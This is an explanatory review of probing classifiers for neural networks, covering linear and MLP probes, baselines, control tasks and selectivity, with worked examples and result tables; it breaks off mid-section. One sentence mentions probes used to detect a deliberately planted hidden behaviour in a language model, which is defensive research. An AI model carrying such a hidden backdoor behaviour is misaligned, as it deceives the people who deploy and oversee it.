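# Probing classifiers: reading what neural networks encode, and the limits of the method

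## What a probing classifier is and how an experiment runs

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the internal activity of a larger neural network. The larger network is already trained, for example to translate or to predict the next word of a text, and it does not change while the probe learns. If a probe can tell from the network's activity whether a word is a noun or a verb, the activity carries information about parts of speech, even though nobody taught the network grammar. Researchers use probes because they can read every number inside a network and still not know what the numbers represent.

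In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2022) traces it to two papers from 2015. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained classifiers to predict a word's part of speech, case, gender, number or tense from its embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents the word. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015), did the same for attributes of the things that words refer to. A year later, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the idea to image recognition in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once, and insisted that the measurement must not influence the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place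 the method's most productive years between 2016 and 2019, but still count probes "among the most widely used tools" for analysing representations. One of their recent examples is from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who used linear probes to detect, from the activations alone, when a deliberately planted hidden behaviour had become active in a language model.

### Layers and representations

A neural network computes in stages called layers. The input arrives as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a list of values for each word. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and typically passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations. The vector of activations that a layer produces for one input is the representation of the input at that layer.

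Networks that process text usually produce one such vector for each word token, or occurrence of a word. The word type "put" is a single entry in the vocabulary, but its tokens can have different representations in "they put it away yesterday" and "they put it away every night". Köhn's embeddings had one vector per type, so his classifiers had to give "put" the same tense everywhere.

Belinkov calls the original network f and the probe g. The network maps an input x to an output y, and f_l(x) is its representation of x at layer l. The probe maps f_l(x) to a prediction of the property z. The two tasks can be unrelated. For example, f might sort texts into favourable and unfavourable ones while g tries to predict parts of speech from f's activations.

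### The steps of an experiment

Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) ran a standard probing experiment in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a network f on two million sentence pairs to translate English into another language. Then they froze it, fixing all its parameters, and used it only as a source of vectors. They fed it English sentences and collected the 500 activations for each word token at each of its four layers.

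The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text with a part-of-speech tag on every word, so each vector f_l(x) had a label z, one of 34 tags. Belinkov and colleagues trained the probe g on about 908,000 labelled tokens and used another 40,000 to pick its best version. The probe then tagged 54,000 tokens from sentences outside its training data, and its score was the share it tagged correctly. They repeated this with a new probe for each layer and compared the layers.

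The probe is scored on a separate test set because a probe with many parameters can memorise its training examples. Sometimes using different sentences for the test is not enough, because the probe can also memorise individual words. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, tested whether the vector for a whole sentence reveals the tense of its main verb, with 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for the test. They let no verb form appear as a main verb in both sets, so memorising that "announced" is a past form would not help the probe on the test.

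Freezing the network also reduces the computation probing needs. Since the activations never change, a researcher can run the network over the data once, save the vectors and train any number of probes on them. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, but could read the stored activations for about 6,000 a second from disk. They also attached probes to networks still in training, where they had to block the gradient, the signal training uses to adjust parameters, from passing from the probe into the network.

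Belinkov writes the resulting score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f is the network, D_O is the data set on which f learned its own task, and D_P is the labelled data set for the probe. The notation includes all four because a score of, say, 92 per cent describes their combination, and changing any one of them can change the score.

The researcher must choose z before the experiment starts, so a probe can detect only properties someone thought to look for. Belinkov adds that the choice depends on which annotated data sets exist, and these are often in English and cover only a few properties. He says it also depends on prior opinions about what matters to the network's task, which can bias the conclusions.

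### Linear probes and MLP probes

The simplest probe in common use is the linear probe:

g(h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the representation, A is a table of weights with one row for each label, and b holds one extra number per label. To score a label, the probe multiplies each activation by the corresponding weight in that label's row, adds up the products and adds the label's entry in b. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts A and b to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average over the training examples of the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.

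Take an invented layer with only two activations, h₁ and h₂, and a probe for nouns and verbs. Say that training has arrived at the rows (2, −1) for nouns and (−1, 1) for verbs, with b = (0, 0.5). Then

noun score = 2h₁ − h₂

verb score = −h₁ + h₂ + 0.5

A token of "dog" with activations (1.5, 0.5) gets a noun score of 2.5 and a verb score of −0.5, and softmax gives "noun" a probability of 0.95. A token of "eat" with activations (0.5, 1.5) gets a noun score of −0.5 and a verb score of 1.5, so "verb" has a probability of 0.88. Suppose the noun "walk", in "a long walk", has activations (1, 1.4). Its noun score is 0.6 and its verb score is 0.9, so the probe wrongly predicts "verb", with a probability of 0.57. On a test set of these three tokens, the probe's accuracy would be two thirds. If "walk" had been a training example, it would have added 0.85 to the sum that training minimizes, compared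 with 0.05 for "dog", and training would have adjusted the weights to reduce that error.

The two scores are equal along the straight line 3h₁ − 2h₂ = 0.5, and all the predicted nouns lie on one side of it. With 500 activations, the boundary is a flat surface in 500 dimensions, and the predicted nouns still lie on one side. Köhn proved that a linear classifier gives each label a single convex region, so any point between two "noun" points is also a "noun" point. A high score from a linear probe is therefore fairly strong evidence of how the network has arranged its representations.

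Some arrangements of points can't be separated by any linear probe. For example, if two nouns are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and two verbs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), any line leaves at least one of the four words on the wrong side. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe has one or more hidden layers between the representation and the output, and two hidden units are enough here. The first can output h₁ + h₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the second can do the same with −h₁ − h₂. Their sum is 2 for both nouns and 0 for both verbs, so a linear output layer can separate the two classes.

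Alain and Bengio preferred linear probes, partly because their training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Conneau and colleagues built large training sets so that they could train bigger probes, in case the sentence vectors encoded a property nonlinearly. The four-word example shows a drawback of bigger probes. The probe there computed something that no single weighted sum of the activations supplies, so its perfect score is partly due to the probe's own computation.

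### What to compare a score with

The translation network's probes tagged parts of speech with about 92 per cent accuracy. A look-up table that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data, without using the network, scores 91.95 per cent, because most English words keep to one part of speech most of the time. Belinkov and colleagues also tried semantic tags, which draw finer distinctions, such as that between "herself" in "Sarah bought herself a book" and in "Sarah herself bought a book". On these tags, the probes on the top layer scored about 88 per cent and the look-up table scored 82.00. The semantic result is much better evidence that the network had encoded something about words in context, because the probes beat the table by about six percentage points.

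Probe accuracy can also be compared with an upper bound. Belinkov and colleagues trained all the weights of a network of the same general design directly on each tagging task, and it reached 95.55 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 91.41 per cent on semantic tags. The probes' accuracy was about two thirds of the way from the look-up table's to this upper bound on semantic tags, but barely above the look-up table's on parts of speech.

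The weakest baseline is the score of a classifier that always gives the most common label. A probe must beat this score to be worth reporting, and Belinkov and colleagues remark that some earlier successes in part-of-speech probing had beaten no stronger baseline. Stronger baselines apply a classifier to the raw input, or to an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Conneau and colleagues reported all of these. The table gives their accuracies, in per cent, for three properties and one encoder design (an encoder here is a network that turns a sentence into a single vector).

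| What the classifier works from | Tense of the main verb | Number of the object | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (majority label) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted word counts | 77.7 | 64.0 | 97.8 |
| Average of the word embeddings | 89.1 | 79.8 | 91.6 |
| Untrained encoder | 89.2 | 81.9 | 88.8 |
| Encoder after English–French translation training | 89.5 | 89.1 | 58.3 |
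| Estimated human ceiling | 85.0 | 86.5 | 100 |

The probe for tense scores 89.5 per cent on the encoder trained to translate and 89.2 per cent on the untrained one, so the high score is not evidence that training taught the encoder about tense. In 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most verbs in the sentence, so a rough average of all the words is usually enough to predict it. Training raises accuracy by seven points for the number of the object (singular or plural) and lowers it by thirty for the presence of particular words.

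Several scores exceed the "ceiling" in the last row. An automatic parser supplied the labels for tense and number, and the ceiling is the share of these labels that a linguist found correct in a sample of 200 sentences. A classifier that scores above the ceiling has probably learned some of the parser's mistakes, which is how Conneau and colleagues explained the very high scores of an encoder they had trained to reproduce the parser's output.

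A network with random weights can support a good probe because the weights scramble the input without destroying it. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that untrained networks came within 3 percentage points of their best trained model on parts of speech, and within 8 on a set of 1,327 finer grammatical tags. They suspected that the probes were reading the identities of neighbouring words from the activations and memorising which combinations go with which tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, and here the untrained networks beat every trained one. When they cut the probes' training data to 1 per cent, the best trained model lost only 2 points on parts of speech, while the untrained networks fell below the look-up table.

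All these baselines change the classifier's input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a different control, which replaces the labels with random ones that only the probe itself can learn.

### Three claims that a high score may support

Researchers have taken high probe scores as evidence of a representation's quality, of how readable or extractable its information is, and even of how the network does its own task. Belinkov, who lists these and other interpretations, complains that such terms are often used without a precise definition. Most of them amount to one of three claims, each tested in the following sections.

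The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that some probe can predict it from the representation better than the baselines can. A score and a good set of comparisons can establish this directly. A low score does not establish that the property is not decodable, because the probe may have been too simple, as Barez and colleagues point out. In the four-word example, a linear probe must fail on a property that an MLP probe decodes perfectly.

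A stronger claim is that the property is easy to extract, meaning that a simple probe or a small amount of data is enough to decode it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by printing a picture of a lion beside a page of hexadecimal code for the same picture. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only in the picture. Similarly, the later layers of ResNet-50 compute everything from the pixels and cannot add information about what an image shows, yet Alain and Bengio found that the error of a linear probe for the image's class falls from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent at the last layer they probed. Zhang and Bowman's results with smaller training sets are also evidence about ease of extraction. Trained and untrained networks looked nearly alike on parts of speech when the probes had all the data, and differed clearly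 only when examples were scarce.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the property, meaning that a change to the property's encoding would change the network's output. People who ask what a network "knows" usually want to know this, but a probe's score cannot establish it. Researchers train the probe g after the network f, on a different task, and the score doesn't depend on what f later does with its activations. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can hold information "left over" from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe would decode that information just as well. To find out whether the network depends on the information, researchers have to intervene by altering the activations and observing the output.

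## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may tag parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy because the network has arranged its activations by part of speech, or because the probe itself learned the task from hundreds of thousands of tagged words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, John Hewitt and Percy Liang point out that if a representation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn from the representation any task it could have learned from the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the same work, compares this to training a network to classify a camera's pictures, which would not lead anyone to conclude that the camera had learned to classify them.

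The post also gives a toy example, in which a language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network represents each word by one of two symbols, M and N. Q words get M, while R and S words both get N. A probe that sees only the symbol can't tell R from S, and its errors show that the network doesn't distinguish them. But real representations are long vectors that usually also encode the word's identity. A probe that can read the identity can memorise from its training labels that the word b is an R and the word c is an S. It then scores perfectly, although the network never separated the two classes.

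This shortcut works well in English, as the look-up table of most frequent tags showed. To measure how well a given probe can use it, Hewitt and Liang trained the probe on a task that can be solved only that way.

### Random labels for word types

Let V be the vocabulary, the set of all word types in a corpus. For each type v in V, the researcher draws a label C(v) at random, independently of all the other types, and gives it to every token of v in the training and test data. The control labels for a sentence x₁, …, x_T are then

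C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T)

The control task uses the same activations and the same set of labels as the real task, which for parts of speech means 45 tags. Hewitt and Liang drew each C(v) from the distribution of real tags over tokens, so a tag that covers 10 per cent of the corpus had a 10 per cent chance at each draw. This keeps the label frequencies of the two tasks similar, though they say the exact distribution isn't crucial.

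Suppose that "dog" is randomly assigned the tag for adverbs and "walk" the tag for numbers. "Walk" is then tagged as a number in both "a long walk" and "they walk home", although its real tag changes from noun to verb. The tag for "cat" is drawn separately, so the fact that "cat" and "dog" are both nouns doesn't help a probe predict it. To succeed, the probe has to identify the word from each vector and output the label it has memorized for that word.

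Because the label depends only on the word type, a probe can learn it from some tokens of that type and apply it to others. The labels are drawn at random, so the network can't have learned them during its own training. Hewitt and Liang conclude that only the probe can learn a control task, a claim others later disputed.

Their other control task concerns syntax. In a dependency analysis, every word except the root attaches to another word, its parent. The probe receives the vectors of the whole sentence and predicts the position of each word's parent, a number from 1 to the sentence length T. For each word type, Hewitt and Liang drew one of three rules with equal probability: attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They used rules instead of fixed random positions because a five-word sentence, for example, has no position 17. The table applies invented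 draws to a short sentence.

| Position and word | Real parent | Rule drawn for the type | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 The | 2 (dog) | last word | 5 |
| 2 dog | 3 (chased) | itself | 2 |
| 3 chased | none (root) | first word | not scored |
| 4 a | 5 (cat) | itself | 4 |
| 5 cat | 3 (chased) | first word | 1 |

In "A dog slept on the mat", "dog" again attaches to itself, and "the" attaches to position 6. Unlike real parents, the control labels don't form a tree, but the scoring treats each word separately, so the two tasks have the same possible outputs.

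### Selectivity and the control ceiling

The researcher trains one probe on the real labels and another of the same design on the control labels, and subtracts:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Even a perfect memoriser can't reach 100 per cent on the control task, because nothing in the training data reveals the labels of new words. Suppose the test set has 1,000 tokens, and 960 of them belong to types that also occur in the training data. The perfect memoriser gets all 960 right. On the other 40 it has to guess, and if guesses are right 15 per cent of the time, it gets another 6. The ceiling is 966 out of 1,000, or 96.6 per cent. In general, if a share s of the test tokens belongs to known types and a guess succeeds with probability g,

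ceiling = s + (1 − s)g = 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.966

Suppose two probes both tag 97 per cent of these tokens correctly on the real task, but one scores 92 per cent on the control task and the other 70. Their selectivities are 5 and 27 points. At 97 per cent real accuracy, the lowest possible selectivity on this test set is 0.4 points, for a probe that memorises everything. A probe that could memorise nothing would score about 15 per cent on the control task, giving a selectivity of about 82 points. The two probes are invented but realistic, since Hewitt and Liang measured similar differences between MLP and linear probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model.

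### How to read the number

The probe with a selectivity of 5 points can learn arbitrary labels for nearly all the words it has seen, so it could have reached 97 per cent on the real task by identifying words and memorising a tag for most of them. It could also have reached a similar score by reading parts of speech that the network encodes very well, and low selectivity doesn't show which happened. Researchers can restrict the probe and test it again. If the more limited probe stays as accurate on the real task but becomes less accurate on the control task, its score is better evidence of what the representation encodes.

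The probe with a selectivity of 27 points is better evidence. From the same activations, it gets only 700 of the 1,000 arbitrary labels right but 970 of the real tags. Memorising individual words can't easily explain this gap. The representation probably groups tokens in a way that matches the tags, so the probe can learn a few general rules. Barez and colleagues go further, saying high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is fair if it means that something in the activations predicts the property better than memorised word labels would, but that something may not be the property itself.

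A probe that relies on a correlate of a property can be as selective as one that reads the property itself. On the tense data of Conneau and colleagues, a probe that read only the majority tense, the one that most verbs in the sentence have, would score about 95 per cent. A control task that gave each main-verb form a random tense would make the majority tense useless, and the probe would fall to about 50 per cent. Its selectivity would then be about 45 points, without using the main verb at all. This happens because random labels cut the link between the activations and the property, but also the link between the activations and everything correlated with the property.

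High selectivity also can't show that the network uses the property, because neither of the two accuracies depends on what the later layers do.

Selectivity can be negative, which means that the probe did better at memorising the control labels than at the real task. One of Hewitt and Liang's MLP probes had a selectivity of −0.7 on dependency edges. Memorising can be easier there because the control label depends only on one word's identity and, at most, the length of the sentence, while the real parent depends on how several words relate to each other. A probe with negative selectivity can still have high accuracy on the real task, and the negative value doesn't mean that the representation lacks syntax. Selectivities are also hard to compare across tasks, because some control tasks are easier to memorise than others. For each word, a probe has to memorise one of 45 tags in the part-of-speech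 control task, but one of only three rules in the dependency control task.

Selectivity is also of little use without the real-task accuracy beside it. A probe with 60 per cent accuracy on the real task and 20 per cent on the control task has a selectivity of 40 points, more than either probe above, but it mislabels four in every ten words. Hewitt and Liang ask for both high accuracy on the real task and low accuracy on the control task.

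### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes* points out that an untrained-network baseline, which changes the representation but keeps the real labels, doesn't directly measure what the probe can do by itself. A control task can help interpret the baseline. Suppose a probe scores 97 per cent on both a trained and an untrained network, but its control accuracy is much lower on the trained one. The probe probably relied on word identities in the untrained network and on something else in the trained one, so the equal scores don't show that training added nothing. Hewitt and Liang found such a case in ELMo.

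A control task also differs from a task with completely random labels. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues used such labels in 2017, giving every training example its own random label, and showed that neural networks can fit them. Fitting them does not help on new examples, whose labels are unrelated, so a probe of any size should score at chance on a test set. A control task instead assigns one random label to each word type, so a probe that memorises well also scores well on the test set, and its control accuracy measures how much it can memorise.

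Many recent papers nevertheless shuffle labels example by example. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 with the true labels for a three-way classification on 13 language models. With shuffled labels, the average accuracy was 0.332, about the 0.333 expected by chance. The paper takes the gap as evidence that the probe isn't "simply separating arbitrary classes". The shuffle confirms that the evaluation gives chance accuracy when the labels carry no information. But a probe that had memorised a label for every word type would also pass this test, so the result is little evidence against memorisation.

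*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar control, which permutes the training labels but not the test labels, and adds two others. One compresses each representation to 64 numbers with a random projection. The other replaces the representation with counts of short character sequences from the input text. The character counts are the better check on shortcuts because they show how well a classifier can predict the labels from the wording alone.

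The meaning of "selectivity" has changed along with the method. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's term, but it shuffles labels and divides the difference between task and control accuracy by the control accuracy. If the labels are balanced and the control is at chance, a perfect probe gets a ratio of 1 on a two-way task and 9 on a ten-way task. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the number of labels, and readers can't compare it with Hewitt and Liang's figures.

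### Does a random task measure only the probe?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where control tasks and untrained networks led to opposite conclusions. They wanted a probe that could learn very little by itself, so they used no separate classifier. They gave GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and read the tag from the model's prediction of the next symbol. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a prefix, 200 vectors that precede the text and steer the model towards the task.

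The prefix reached 94.28 per cent accuracy on part-of-speech tagging with the trained GPT-2. With random weights in GPT-2 it reached 13.14 per cent, barely above the 12.58 per cent from always guessing the most common tag. A conventional MLP probe reached 47.89 per cent on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that prompting learns much less by itself and is more selective. They then ran the control task, in which each distinct word is assigned a random tag. The table shows the accuracies in per cent.

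| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

By the control task, prompting is the least selective of the three methods. Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, which implies that control accuracy should be about the same whichever representation the probe reads. But control accuracy fell for all three methods when they switched to the untrained network, and for prompting it fell from 74.48 to 7.66. A probe solves the control task by identifying words, and the trained network made word identities much easier to extract. A representation can therefore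 contain information that solves the task even when the labels are random.

The objection shows that control accuracy does not measure the probe alone. It is weaker against selectivity as a description of a probe and a representation together, which is how Hewitt and Liang mostly use it. If two probes are trained on the same activations, the one with lower control accuracy still memorises less from them. Comparing representations is riskier, because a difference in selectivity may only reflect how easily words can be identified from each one.

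Nor is it clear that prompting deserved its good verdict. The prefix works by steering GPT-2's layers, and with random weights there may be nothing useful to steer. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves and concede that the prefix can still learn from its training data, as it apparently learned the most common tag. Its failure on an untrained network may therefore say little about how much it can memorise with a trained one. (Other critics deny that memorisation deserves a penalty at all.)

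### Controls where there are no word types

Control tasks can be built for any unit that recurs in both the training and the test data. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed language models for 12 properties, some of which depend on more than one word, such as how probable a word is after the previous two. For these properties, they assigned a random value to each pair or triple of words, because a probe could also memorise the real value for each pair or triple. The targets were numbers, so they computed selectivity from R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts, instead of accuracy.

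*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that a word-type control has nothing to measure when the task is counting characters with a language model, because token identity alone gives a probe no basis for an answer. This holds only if the test words are absent from the probe's training data, since the number of r's in a word is fixed by the word type and a probe could memorise it. With only new words, s is zero in the formula above and the control ceiling falls to chance.

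Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to deal with the possibility that their probe used token position as a shortcut. They had two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason in writing about questions from 25 tasks, and saved the representation of every token in the reasoning. They then inserted each representation into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the representation "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise, and used a linear probe to predict this label. Representations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by estimating a token's position and predicting the label from the success rate there.

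They built two controls against this. Suppose the answer at position 10 is right for 30 of 100 questions. The "origin" control gives all 100 representations at position 10 the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang give all tokens of "dog" the same tag. The within-position control shuffles the labels at position 10, so 30 of the 100 are still labeled "recovering", but which 30 is random. A probe can beat chance on the shuffled labels only by using each position's success rate.

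Most insertions fail, so Mehrafarin and Konstas scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering representation above a random failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. They calculated selectivity as the difference between AUROCs. These are the averages over the 25 tasks.

| Model and control | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, one random label per position | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 |
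| LLaMA, labels shuffled within a position | 0.836 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen, one random label per position | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Qwen, labels shuffled within a position | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The probes scored above 0.5 on the origin control, so they can evidently read position to some extent. But predicting from each position's real success rate gives an AUROC only about 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so position explains little of the real scores. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. The weakest combination was Qwen on questions about causal judgement, with a real AUROC of 0.524. Its selectivity was 0.042 against the shuffled labels and −0.021 against the origin control, so the probe decoded arbitrary position labels slightly better than the real ones.

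In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks on three tasks that require a running record of the input. At each step, the network outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (Parity), how many brackets are open (Dyck), or the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects (S₃). For the control, Jiang shuffled whole label sequences between inputs, so the activations from one input were paired with all the labels from another. Each position keeps its typical labels, and the labels still change from step to step as real ones do, but they belong to the wrong input.

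The best guess from position alone is right 50.00 per cent of the time on Parity, 24.23 on Dyck and 17.71 on S₃. Over ten shuffles and three trained copies of each network, average control accuracies stayed within about 0.2 points of these figures. On the real labels, Jiang's probes reached 100 per cent on Dyck and at least 99.97 on Parity, and the lowest result was 93.83, for a transformer on S₃. Selectivity is therefore about 50 points on Parity and 76 on Dyck. Parity has two equally common labels, so its control accuracy can't fall much below 50 per cent and its selectivity can't rise much above 50 points. So the difference doesn't mean that the networks encode bracket depth better than parity.

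These controls rule out position as the explanation for Jiang's scores. They don't measure the probe's capacity to memorise, because position is the only thing in the shuffled labels that the probe could learn from one input and reuse on another.

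## What control tasks showed about part-of-speech and parsing probes

Hewitt and Liang ran their 2019 experiments on ELMo, which first turns each word into a vector using only its spelling. Two more layers then process the sentence in both directions, so their vectors for a word also depend on the words around it. Most of the experiments in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* use the first of these two layers, which earlier work had found more useful for grammatical tasks.

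Hewitt and Liang trained the probes on 39,832 labelled sentences from the Penn Treebank and scored them on a development set of 1,700 more, with 40,117 tokens. They also used the development set to decide when to stop training, which can make its scores slightly unreliable. Voita and Titov reran the part-of-speech experiment in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) and reported scores on a separate test set. For a probe with two hidden layers, their real-task accuracy was 0.2 points higher than Hewitt and Liang's, and their control accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

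For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with MLP probes that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For dependency edges, a probe has to score every word j in the sentence as the possible parent of word i. The counterpart of the linear probe on this task is a bilinear probe:

score of word j = h_jᵀ A h_i + b

The bilinear probe multiplies every activation of word j by every activation of word i, weights each product by an entry in the table A, and adds up the results. The MLP probes take the two words' vectors joined into one. In both cases, softmax turns the scores into probabilities over the words of the sentence.

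These are the results in per cent, before any attempt to limit the probes. Because of rounding, some selectivities are 0.1 higher or lower than subtracting the listed accuracies would give.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP with two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
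| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, MLP with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges, MLP with two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's running text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its results table that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, described below.)

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised its part-of-speech tagging accuracy by 0.1 points, or about 40 of the 40,117 tokens. It raised accuracy on the control task by 21.6 points, or almost 8,700 tokens. So the hidden layer made the probe much better at memorising arbitrary labels but hardly better at tagging. Even the linear probe learned 71.2 per cent of the arbitrary labels.

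Accuracy on the real part-of-speech task could not vary much between probes, because they were already about as accurate as full taggers. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, Manning put the accuracy of full taggers at about 97.3 per cent and expected little further gain from better machine learning.

The dependency results are harder to interpret, because the MLPs were clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe. One hidden layer added 3.3 points, or more than a thousand correct edges, and two added 4.9. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. But the same MLPs also scored about ten points higher on the control task, so part of their advantage could come from memorising how particular words usually attach.

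### Five ways to limit a probe

Hewitt and Liang tried five ways of restricting their probes, looking for settings that lowered control accuracy without much loss on the real task.

Making a probe smaller can raise its selectivity. An MLP probe can have fewer hidden units, and a linear probe can have a low-rank weight matrix, so that it reduces ELMo's 1,024 activations to a few weighted sums and scores all 45 tags from those. Shrinking the MLP probes helped much more with parts of speech than with dependency edges. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer MLP still tagged 97.2 per cent of the words correctly, and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. On dependency edges, reducing the two-layer MLP to 50 units per layer raised its selectivity only from 1.9 to 3.0 and lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

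Hewitt and Liang cut the training set to 4,000 and then 400 sentences, expecting a probe to need fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise thousands of words. This raised selectivity on parts of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on the real dependency-edge task. Some of the gain in selectivity is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer of the development set's word types, which lowers the highest accuracy a probe can be expected to reach on the control task.

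**Weight decay** adds a penalty for large weights during training. It helped most on dependency edges, where it raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, although accuracy fell from 92.3 to 90.5 per cent. The penalty has to be about the right strength, which a researcher can't know in advance.

Dropout sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden activations to zero at each training step. It was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, but it didn't reliably make MLPs more selective. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on parts of speech. On dependency edges, it slightly raised the selectivity of the one-layer MLP and lowered that of the two-layer MLP, which improved only at a rate of 0.6. The linear probe gained 3.8 points of selectivity and the bilinear probe about 10.

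Hewitt and Liang also tested early stopping, lowering their usual limit of 100,000 training steps to values between 50,000 and 1,500. The lower limits had little effect on parts of speech but made the MLPs more selective on dependency edges.

Dropout's failure with MLPs makes sense, because dropout is meant to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in the training set that don't recur in new data. Control labels do recur in new sentences, so there is no particular reason to expect dropout to discourage memorising them. Dropout at 0.4 raised all four MLPs' accuracy on both the control and real tasks.

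The next table compares this dropout rate with the settings that Hewitt and Liang chose by hand for high selectivity and accuracy.

| Task and probe | Accuracy with dropout | Selectivity with dropout | Chosen limit | Accuracy with chosen limit | Selectivity with chosen limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.1 | 29.8 | rank 10 | 97.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one-layer MLP | 97.5 | 4.1 | 10 units | 97.2 | 16.6 |
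| Part of speech, two-layer MLP | 97.4 | 3.4 | 10 units per layer | 97.2 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 90.4 | 16.7 | weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, one-layer MLP | 93.8 | 0.7 | weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, two-layer MLP | 94.7 | 1.3 | 50 units per layer | 92.8 | 3.0 |

Counting weights is a poor way to judge how much a probe can memorise. The rank-10 linear probe and the 10-unit MLP both reduce 1,024 activations to ten numbers and compute 45 scores from them, so each has about 10,700 weights. The MLP differs only in that it sets negative numbers among the ten to zero. This raises control accuracy from 64.0 to 80.6 per cent, but real accuracy only from 97.0 to 97.2. The small MLP even memorises more than the unrestricted linear probe, which has about 46,000 weights.

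The bilinear probe was less selective under Hewitt and Liang's chosen settings (7.9 points) than under dropout (16.7), although they say those settings were considerably more selective than dropout in all cases. The dependency results also weaken their case for MLPs on syntax. Under the chosen settings, the bilinear probe beats the one-layer MLP on both accuracy and selectivity, and the two-layer MLP's lead over the bilinear probe falls from 4.9 points to 1.8.

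Linear probes have also shown an advantage on word-level tasks in newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models, from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for a word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. On average, linear probes were more selective than MLPs with 64 hidden units on both properties, though the difference on inflection varied a lot between models and languages. Li and Subramani cite Hewitt and Liang in describing regularised linear probes as best practice. Wang and colleagues, who also built control tasks, used linear probes throughout.

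### What the two kinds of probe got wrong

Probes that differ by only 0.1 points in accuracy can differ more in which words they get wrong. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten one-layer MLPs to predict parts of speech and examined which tags each kind confused.

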